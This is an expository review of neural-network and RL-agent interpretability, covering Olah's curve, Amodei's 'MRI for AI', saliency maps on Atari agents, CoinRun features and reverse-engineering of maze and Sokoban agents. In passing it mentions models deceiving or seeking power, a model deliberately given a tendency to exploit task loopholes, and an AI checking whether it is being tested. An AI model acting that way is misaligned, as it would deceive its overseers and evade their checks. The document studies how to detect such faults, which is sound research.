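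The evidence for the rise comes from image classifiers. Olah had found that better classifiers tend to have clearer concepts. For example, InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. The final fall is conjecture. When a commenter asked where the Go program AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve, Olah replied that he could only speculate without examining its network. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped people could understand them with effort. On the downward slope, he expected concepts that are extremely useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master. Hubinger suspected that the fall appears only because the graph assumes an unaided human. If the overseer had AI assistance, the curve might level off at a high point or keep rising.

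Olah and Yosinski could both be right where Olah's curve rises. The curve describes how clear a network's concepts are, and a stronger network may have far more of them. The unexplained total could therefore grow even as each concept became easier to read, much as in the 100-part network. A model's strength also differs from its size, the complexity of its task and the length of its description, although all four often increase together.

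Olah also differs from Lillicrap and Kording on what a finished explanation would look like. He compares interpretability to reverse compilation, which turns a program back into code that people can read. For a neural network, he says, that code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but people could understand it and it would be faithful to the network. His colleague Gabriel Goh proposed testing faithfulness by whether the interpretable version can replace the original with no loss of final accuracy. Li and colleagues' 750 numbers are a much shorter description, but people can't read them. If Olah is right, a longer description takes more work to read but doesn't make the network impossible to understand.

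Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, doubted that anyone could do that work for powerful systems. The classifiers appeared to use concepts close to human ones, but researchers didn't know how the networks constructed those concepts. He argued that they therefore couldn't reason about them with much confidence. An uncorrected search for the input that most activates a unit produces unrecognisable pictures, which he also took as a sign that researchers don't really know what the unit represents.

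Filan's main objection is that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. Human concepts are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Even a concept as simple as the T-maze cue would be hard to find by looking at single units if the network spread it across its hidden state. Olah's team had since explained some of a classifier's internals by inspecting weights and units by hand, but Filan did not expect that method to scale.

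Olah thought it reasonable to worry that methods developed on image classifiers would fail elsewhere. He listed recurrence, reinforcement learning, planning, language and very large size as possible obstacles. He also said that nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress even on vision models, and that critics risked changing the standard for success after that progress was made. The progress was real, but a deep reinforcement learning agent can combine several of these obstacles.

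### Amodei's race

Like Clune, Amodei is mainly concerned with timing. He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. The aim is an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

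Part of his evidence is that Anthropic used an AI system to label 30 million features, which nobody could have done by hand. If AI can also explain networks, people's ability to understand them may grow as the networks do, although people would then have to trust the labels.

Amodei also describes a circuit that names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The circuit reaches the grade of mechanism for one kind of question. The experiment is closer to the MRI, but the investigators knew there was a fault to find. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since he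 says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

The date Amodei forecast for the full MRI is still years away, but his 2027 target for reliably detecting most problems is close. So far the public record shows progress towards something more modest. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. All its recent system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, included evidence from these methods. Anthropic's target for this work was much lower than Amodei's. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), interpretability was to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had moderate confidence in achieving this, compared with high confidence in the rest of the assessment, and warned that applying these techniques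 to a new frontier model might take longer than the release date allowed. It retired the goal that October while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective.

AI development has meanwhile sped up. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated how much Anthropic's own systems were accelerating its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Faster progress leaves interpretability researchers less time, though it does not show that the networks' computations have become harder to describe.

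Some of those researchers no longer aim for a complete account. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems and now measures progress on test tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained the change with an example from Anthropic's work on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". This supports Yosinski's forecast, but only for complete explanations, and the team is betting that prediction and control will be useful without them.

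### The complex-systems critique

Hendrycks and Hiscott regard a modern network as a complex system, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that its parts lack. They believe that researchers who try to trace a network's mechanism are mistakenly treating it like clockwork, which a person can take apart and follow step by step. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. In their view, complexity makes networks both powerful and hard to understand.

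According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if this billion-to-one compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

A network is easier to understand than its file size suggests. Li and colleagues' compressed digit-recognition network suggests that some networks are much larger than they need to be to store what they have learned. People also don't have to hold a whole explanation in mind at once, just as programmers work on parts of the Linux kernel without remembering the rest.

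Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they expect a short explanation to leave out many rare exceptions, and they add that these are often the dangerous cases. "It goes to the coin" was such an explanation of the CoinRun agent's behavior. Li and colleagues' compressed network had to match only 90% of the original's performance, and the missing 10% could include the cases a safety engineer most wants to know about.

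They also point to the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority. These are serious failures, but "nonexistent" is too strong if some of the teams in Amodei's experiment found the planted fault using such tools.

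Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, using representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many units and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge, so they too are promoting their own methods. Representation engineering works on a network's internals and aims to decode and control the network without explaining its mechanism.

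*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, argues that even a full account of an AI's mechanism might not help much in predicting its behavior. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip ahead to their future states. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists have no such shortcut for most ecosystems. If an advanced agent interacting with its environment is like an ecosystem, the most efficient way to find out what it will do is to run it in that environment. Coarse models can still make sound but limited predictions. For example, a forester may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap.

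The post quotes ecologists who conjecture that systems become less predictable as they grow more complex, but only up to a threshold, which may be fairly low. On that view, AI would become harder to understand for a while and then stop getting harder, which neither Yosinski nor Olah expects. The same ecologists note that people can often explain in hindsight what an ecosystem did, so an agent could be unpredictable in detail and its behavior could still be explained mechanistically afterwards.

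The first commenter on the post replied that studying an AI in detail can support broad predictions about it. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works inside can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, change its output and see the AI's behaviour change completely. They could learn something important about the AI this way without being able to predict its every action.

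### General laws instead of a list of parts

Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. They say the obstacle is complexity, "not *opacity*". Researchers can already inspect every part of a network and its training, but lack simple laws for how the parts interact.

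In a few settings such laws already exist. One is the deep linear network, which only multiplies and adds. Its smallest version has two weights in a row, so that it turns an input x into w₂w₁x. Suppose that training should make it output ax, where a is positive, and that the weights start out equal and small. If training moves each weight steadily in the direction that reduces the squared error, then, with a suitable unit of time, the product p = w₁w₂ follows

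dp/dt = 2p(a − p)

At first p is tiny, so it hardly changes. Then it rises quickly and levels off as it approaches a. A network with a larger a gets there sooner. The equation predicts this delay, sudden improvement and plateau without anyone having to work out what each weight does.

Real networks are much more complex than this, so Simon and colleagues look for laws that describe summary quantities. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's performance to its size and to the amount of data and computation used in training. Engineers already use them to decide how to allocate computing power. Other results describe how a network's behaviour becomes simpler as its width or depth approaches infinity, as a gas's behaviour does when it has very many molecules.

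If this programme succeeds, size could make some kinds of understanding easier. Simon and colleagues report that common patterns have increasingly appeared across different systems as applied deep learning has scaled up, and they expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Learning mechanics might therefore suit large networks better than a 32-number T-maze agent, although the T-maze agent would be much easier to study by tracing individual units. Simon and colleagues concede that the mysteries are arguably deeper now than one or two decades ago, so they largely agree with Yosinski about the past but disagree with him about what comes next.

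A law about average performance won't show whether a CoinRun agent is pursuing the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Simon and colleagues don't claim it would. They compare their theory to physics and tracing mechanisms to biology, and expect each to support the other. Their basic description of a learning system starts from a dataset drawn from some distribution and an objective measured on that dataset. This fits reinforcement learning poorly, because an agent produces its own training data. A mechanics of deep reinforcement learning would have to describe how the network and its training data change each other.

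## Can we see what an agent responds to in its input?

Agents that play simple video games are good for testing these forecasts because their input is a picture that people can look at too. Researchers can change one part of the picture and see whether the agent chooses a different action. Repeating this across the screen produces a saliency map.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Saliency maps were already common in research on image classifiers when Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used them to study agents. Their networks took in one grey screen of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and had a recurrent memory of earlier ones. Each network produced a score for every possible action, which a last step converts into probabilities, and an estimate of future reward. To find out how much the scores depended on one area of the screen I,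 they blurred that area:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole screen, M is a mask that is highest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. They chose a blur because covering the area with a grey square would add edges and colours that the network might respond to. The saliency of the area is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores π:

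S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Suppose a Pong agent scores "up" at 2.0, "stay" at 0.5 and "down" at −1.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 0.9 and −0.8. The squared changes are 1.0, 0.16 and 0.04, so S, which is half their sum, is 0.6. If blurring an empty corner only moves "stay" from 0.5 to 0.6, S is 0.005. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation for 256 patches spaced five pixels apart and coloured the screen according to the results. They made a separate map for the agent's estimate of future reward.

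The formula also counts changes that make no difference to the agent's behaviour. If a blur raised all three scores by 1, S would be 1.5, but the probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method, SARFA, that rates each patch for specificity and relevance to pick out what matters to the chosen action in particular.

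Memory is a bigger problem because the blur affects only the current screen. Whatever the network has stored from earlier screens stays intact, so the map can't show a remembered cue like the one in the T-maze. Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the memory's contents by 1%, which changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They acknowledged that the policy might simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

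### What the maps showed, and a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell from watching their Space Invaders agent play whether it was aiming or just firing at dense groups of aliens. In the maps, a single alien became salient before the agent shot at it, which they took as evidence of aiming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, good agents often dig a tunnel and send the ball through it to bounce along the top. The tunnel's location suddenly became salient and stayed so until the tunnel was finished.

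Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. While the ball approached, saliency fell almost entirely on the agent's paddle and not on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the opponent is predictable. It is also possible that the agent's memory already held the ball's path, in which case blurring the ball for a single frame would have little effect.

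In one experiment, researchers tested saliency maps on agents for which they already knew what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's most probable move, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, because the hint pixels were salient only for the agents that could use them.

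Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout. The share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw saliency maps. This is useful to an auditor because the maps exposed a fault that scores and ordinary observation did not. But the hint was a small, fixed group of pixels with a single possible use, and most things in a game are harder to interpret.

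### Changing the game to check the explanation

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In 40 of these, researchers went beyond describing what was salient and proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support. In one of those cases, experimenters suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. Other claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

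Atrey and colleagues then proposed three explanations of their own after watching agents and their maps, and tested each by changing the state of the game. They used Toybox, a version of some Atari games in which an experimenter can move any object. Shifting a wall of bricks gives a normal picture of a slightly different situation, whereas blurring a patch gives a picture the game would never produce.

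If a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, as is popularly thought, moving the tunnel sideways should move the saliency with it. Instead, shifting the bricks left weakened the saliency around the tunnel, and shifting them right strengthened it. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the pattern either.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game somewhat like Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent might be using it to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by amounts that varied with the change, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The second test checked the impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. Measurements over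 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

None of the three explanations held up. Atrey and colleagues didn't test the 46 published claims, so their results don't show how many of those were false. The maps may still have been accurate. Changing the score made the Amidar agent play worse, so the score did matter, as the map indicated, and the Breakout network may respond differently to bricks on the left and on the right. The mistake was to see that the output depended on an area of the screen and infer from this what the agent was trying to do.

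Pong is another example of this mistake. The opponent follows the ball by a fixed rule, so its position also shows where the ball is. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), agents had learned to rely on that shortcut, and agents generally fail on simplified versions of the games they trained on. When experimenters hid the opponent, the agent could no longer return the ball. The maps in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent aims the ball past its opponent. They correctly mark the opponent as important, but they don't show that the agent uses it to locate the ball.

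Saliency maps work better when researchers use them only to predict what an agent depends on. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of each object's pixels and compared agents trained with four algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with two of the algorithms and about 20% in the others. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the agents with high brick saliency lost nearly all their reward, while the others played as before. Altering the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other ways of computing saliency produced the same difference between the algorithms.

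That is the grade of prediction, and it is valuable because the agents' ordinary scores would not have revealed the weakness. But the method only covers objects that a person has thought to label in advance, and it does not explain the mechanism.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in cases where they had set the correct answer themselves. To address this, Maier and colleagues built a software copy of the Atari console, whose processor is a cheaper version of the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. The copy matches a standard emulator exactly on 64 games and lets researchers trace how each byte of memory affects each pixel. Researchers can therefore check an explanation of the console against its known workings, but they still have no such reference for the neural network playing on it.

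### Features inside a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the features inside an agent's network, not just the screen. They trained the agent on CoinRun for about two billion steps. Its network had no memory and received one 64-by-64 picture at a time, with the agent's speed shown as two grey squares in a corner. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the network's value estimate was roughly its estimated probability of finishing the level.

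They first tried to compute the input that most strongly activates each unit. This method had worked well on image classifiers, but here it produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. They attribute this to how little vision the game requires. A few coloured pixels are enough to identify a buzzsaw, and a detector for those pixels behaves unpredictably on the strange images that the method generates.

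So they used pictures from real play instead. They took a few thousand of these and calculated how much each activation in the third of the network's five filter layers contributed to the value estimate. If a is the layer's list of activations and F is the rest of the network, the contributions are

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The researchers raised all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, added up how strongly the value responded to each one along the way, and multiplied each total by that activation's actual level. The resulting contributions sum exactly to F(a) − F(0), the difference in value between the layer's actual activations and a layer of zeros. A standard compression method then grouped activations that tended to contribute together into a handful of features. The researchers named each feature by looking at the pictures that activated it most. One responded to coins,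 another to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left.

Some features also responded to things their labels don't name. The coin feature, for example, responded to the grey square in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed.

The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and Hilton and colleagues could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it had no information about the saw until the saw reappeared, too late for the agent to avoid it. They also found what they called hallucinations. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In another frame, the crouching agent registered as a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%.

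These were picked examples, so Hilton and colleagues tested the labels by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone (I is the matrix that changes nothing). They built P into the weights of the next layer, which made the edit permanent, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

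| Cause of failure | Original | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving-enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The edits were well targeted. Failures involving right-moving enemies also rose in the last column, but enemies can turn around, so the same blindness may explain this. But the edited agent was only partly blind. When the experimenters made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit a buzzsaw in 32.2% of levels, so the network must have some other way of detecting them. Repeating the edit produced at most about 50% blindness before other abilities suffered.

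This work goes further than any saliency map in this section. Hilton and colleagues decode objects, explain part of how the agent gets from objects to its value estimate, and control behaviour well enough to predict which hazards will kill the edited agent. Their edits only make the agent worse, and they list improving an agent this way as an open question.

The coin feature also shows that an agent may not be pursuing an object that raises its value estimate. When researchers later ran the same network on levels with the coin moved, the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. Hilton and colleagues had already described how a misleading contribution could arise. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the end coming into view should raise the value by 2 points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for one and −1 for the other,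 and training can't distinguish between the two splits.

The coin may still have had some effect. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than would be expected if it were invisible and agents ran into it only by chance. Armstrong and colleagues attribute their agent's small advantage over random rightward movement to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

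### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features almost only in the third filter layer, which detects objects. CoinRun, the game they studied, rearranges these objects at random in each new level. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. Its rules are also few and simple, and the later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to decipher.

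They therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only if ..." at that level. The "only if" half rests on the idea that training doesn't push a network to learn general features when memorising works just as well. They don't intend the "if" half strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task, but they expect it to hold very often.

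To test this, they trained networks of the same design on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two for each set size. Two researchers independently judged eight features in each network by whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table averages the results over both networks and both judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
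|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All these networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. With 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how long each level lasts. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects, presumably because these are enough to tell levels apart. Nobody could name such a feature, because the things that activate it have nothing in common except where they happened to appear. Memorising 100,000 levels is much harder than learning to detect buzzsaws, and a feature that detects buzzsaws is easy to name.

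Networks of the same size were easier to interpret when trained on the more complex task. This is a counterexample to any simple rule that complexity makes agents harder to understand. The result resembles the rising part of the curve proposed by Olah, who also worked on this study, although here the features improved because the training was more varied, not because the network design was stronger. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that memorising shuffled labels takes far more numbers than learning a rule, but Hilton and colleagues didn't measure the length of the description their networks needed. They hoped that interpretation might become easier as models take on more complex tasks.

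They also called the hypothesis "highly unproven", and the evidence is thin. The judges sometimes disagreed badly. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. Features became no more interpretable as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, even though the agents got better at new levels. Network design also mattered. A network with 5 filter layers, compared with 12 in an earlier design, gathered the interpretable features into a single layer.

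Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies saliency maps to five kinds of CoinRun agent, but with only 10 levels for each, so it can't show what more variety would do. Beylier and colleagues came closer by training a simulated arm to press whichever of four coloured buttons a display indicated. When the buttons stayed in place, the agent could find them using feedback from its joints. When the buttons moved during training, they became significantly more salient in the agent's visual input. Variety made the agent depend on the object that a person would look at, as the hypothesis would predict, but Beylier and colleagues didn't assess whether its internal features were easier to interpret. The agents with moving buttons also performed far worse.

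Hilton and colleagues' own attempts to add visual variety are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. They retrained the network with randomly generated artwork for the game's objects, and separately added noise to the pictures, but the search for preferred inputs still produced clouds of colour. They suspect that variety helps only if the network has to deal with it to solve the task.

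Varying some features of the training levels also doesn't teach an agent to respond to a feature that stays fixed. Agents trained on a hundred thousand CoinRun levels with varied platforms and enemies didn't learn to pursue the coin when it was always at the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough to make an agent pursue it anywhere.

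## How far have small agents been reverse-engineered?

We can know that a CoinRun agent runs right instead of pursuing the coin without knowing what in its network makes it do so. Researchers have come closer to explaining two other small agents, one that looks for cheese in a maze and one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both move around a grid, and parts of their networks preserve the grid's layout, so researchers can often match an activation to a place on the grid.

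### A maze agent with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent as another test of ambiguous goals. It starts in the bottom-left corner of a random maze, receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. They trained 15 networks, each with 3.5 million weights, on 100,000 mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the fifth network.

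When experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, this agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. This agent could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, but sometimes to the wrong place. In the training mazes, an agent that headed for the cheese from the start would earn almost the same reward as one that headed for the corner and went to the cheese once it was close, so training did little to favour one over the other.

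The cheese still affected the agent's behaviour. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes with what they call a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. As in CoinRun, a little variation in training made a difference. The two networks trained with the smallest cheese regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five block.

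Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, removing a little over a third of the errors. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The larger each distance was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese. The effect of the last distance is odd because walls can make the route long even when the straight-line distance is short. Mini and colleagues suspect that the sight of cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, although they were more confident about the effect of the number of steps.

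### Moving the cheese inside the network

Each filter in a layer produces a grid of activations called a channel. A layer about halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose activations tracked the cheese's location in the maze.

They tested these channels with a form of activation patching, running the agent in one maze but replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location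 to the rest of the network, but they also carry something else that affects the agent's choice.

A hand-made edit was even simpler. The researchers set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to 5.5. The agent then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated

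P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the agent takes each correct step on the direct path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These aren't success rates. On a ten-step path with P at 0.695, the agent would walk the whole way without a wrong step only about 2.6% of the time, though it could also recover from a mistake and still arrive.

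Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. When the researchers inserted activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent still went to the top right in most of their examples.

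Mini and colleagues also tried steering the agent. They recorded the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it. The cheese vector seems to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place more than the goal of reaching it. If it represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit. In most of the examples, subtracting it was like hiding the cheese from the agent, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

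The researchers could decode where the cheese is, predict the agent's choice moderately well, and partly control it. But they explained little of the mechanism. They did not work out how the later layers turn the cheese's location into a step, or how the network chooses between going to the cheese and going to the corner.

### A Sokoban agent that does better with time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Here is a board small enough to solve by hand, with an outer wall all round it:

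| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | |
| **B** | player | box | | |
| **C** | | | wall | target |

The solution is to push the box right twice, from B2 to B4, then walk round through A3 and A4 and push it down. Pushing it down first would trap it permanently at C2, with the outer wall below it and another wall to its right.

A conventional program would solve this with a simulator and a search procedure that tries out moves in advance. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a model-free agent could learn to plan without either. Their best all-round network has three recurrent layers, whose hidden state consists of grids that match the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares, apart from a shortcut that spreads summaries of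 the whole board.

The agent trained on levels with four boxes. It solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate moves ahead, and it also did well on levels with up to seven boxes. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the experimenters made it wait for a few steps at the start, though it received no new information during the wait. Waiting did not help a simpler recurrent network without the grids.

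Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so these results couldn't show what the network was doing internally.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internals of an agent of the same design. They counted it as planning only if, beyond behaving well, it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

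They guessed that such an agent would store its plan square by square, so they trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it wouldn't. On the board above, the correct answers are "right" for B2 and B3, "down" for B4, and "never" for the other nine squares. A second set of probes predicted the agent's own movements. The researchers got the correct answers for training and testing by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did.

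The probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for the square in question. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. As a further check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. A probe that always answered "never" would get nine of our twelve squares right without finding any of the plan, so they scored the probes with macro F1. This measures how well a probe finds the true cases of each answer while avoiding false alarms, and gives all five answers equal weight.

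Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which supports the guess that the network stores its plan square by square.

Bush and colleagues then drew the probe's outputs as arrows on the board to see how they changed. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, the arrows first followed a shorter route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes through its layers, the arrows predicted its eventual actions more accurately. The network appears to use the waiting time to improve its plan, which could explain Guez and colleagues' result.

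In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a similar plan in their own copy of the agent, which has 1.29 million weights. On hard levels, their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

They also explained a habit that someone watching the agent would probably have called a fault. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. It had learned to do this to gain time for planning. The circles mostly happen in the first few steps of a level. The agent's plan is usually worse than normal when a circle begins, and then improves faster than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles.

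### Making the agent follow a different plan

Both groups also edited the plan to test whether the network uses it. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

After edits to the last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random edits of the same size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. Editing the box plan in the first layer succeeded in 56.2%. The edits altered only part of the route, but in the examples shown the decoded plan usually changed along all of it. This suggests that the network had built a new plan around the edit.

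These were 25 hand-made levels of each type, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on ordinary hard levels and had less success. Editing the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. The agent tended to resist pushes that would trap a box and often returned to a better plan once they stopped editing. Editing the plan for the agent's own movement worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

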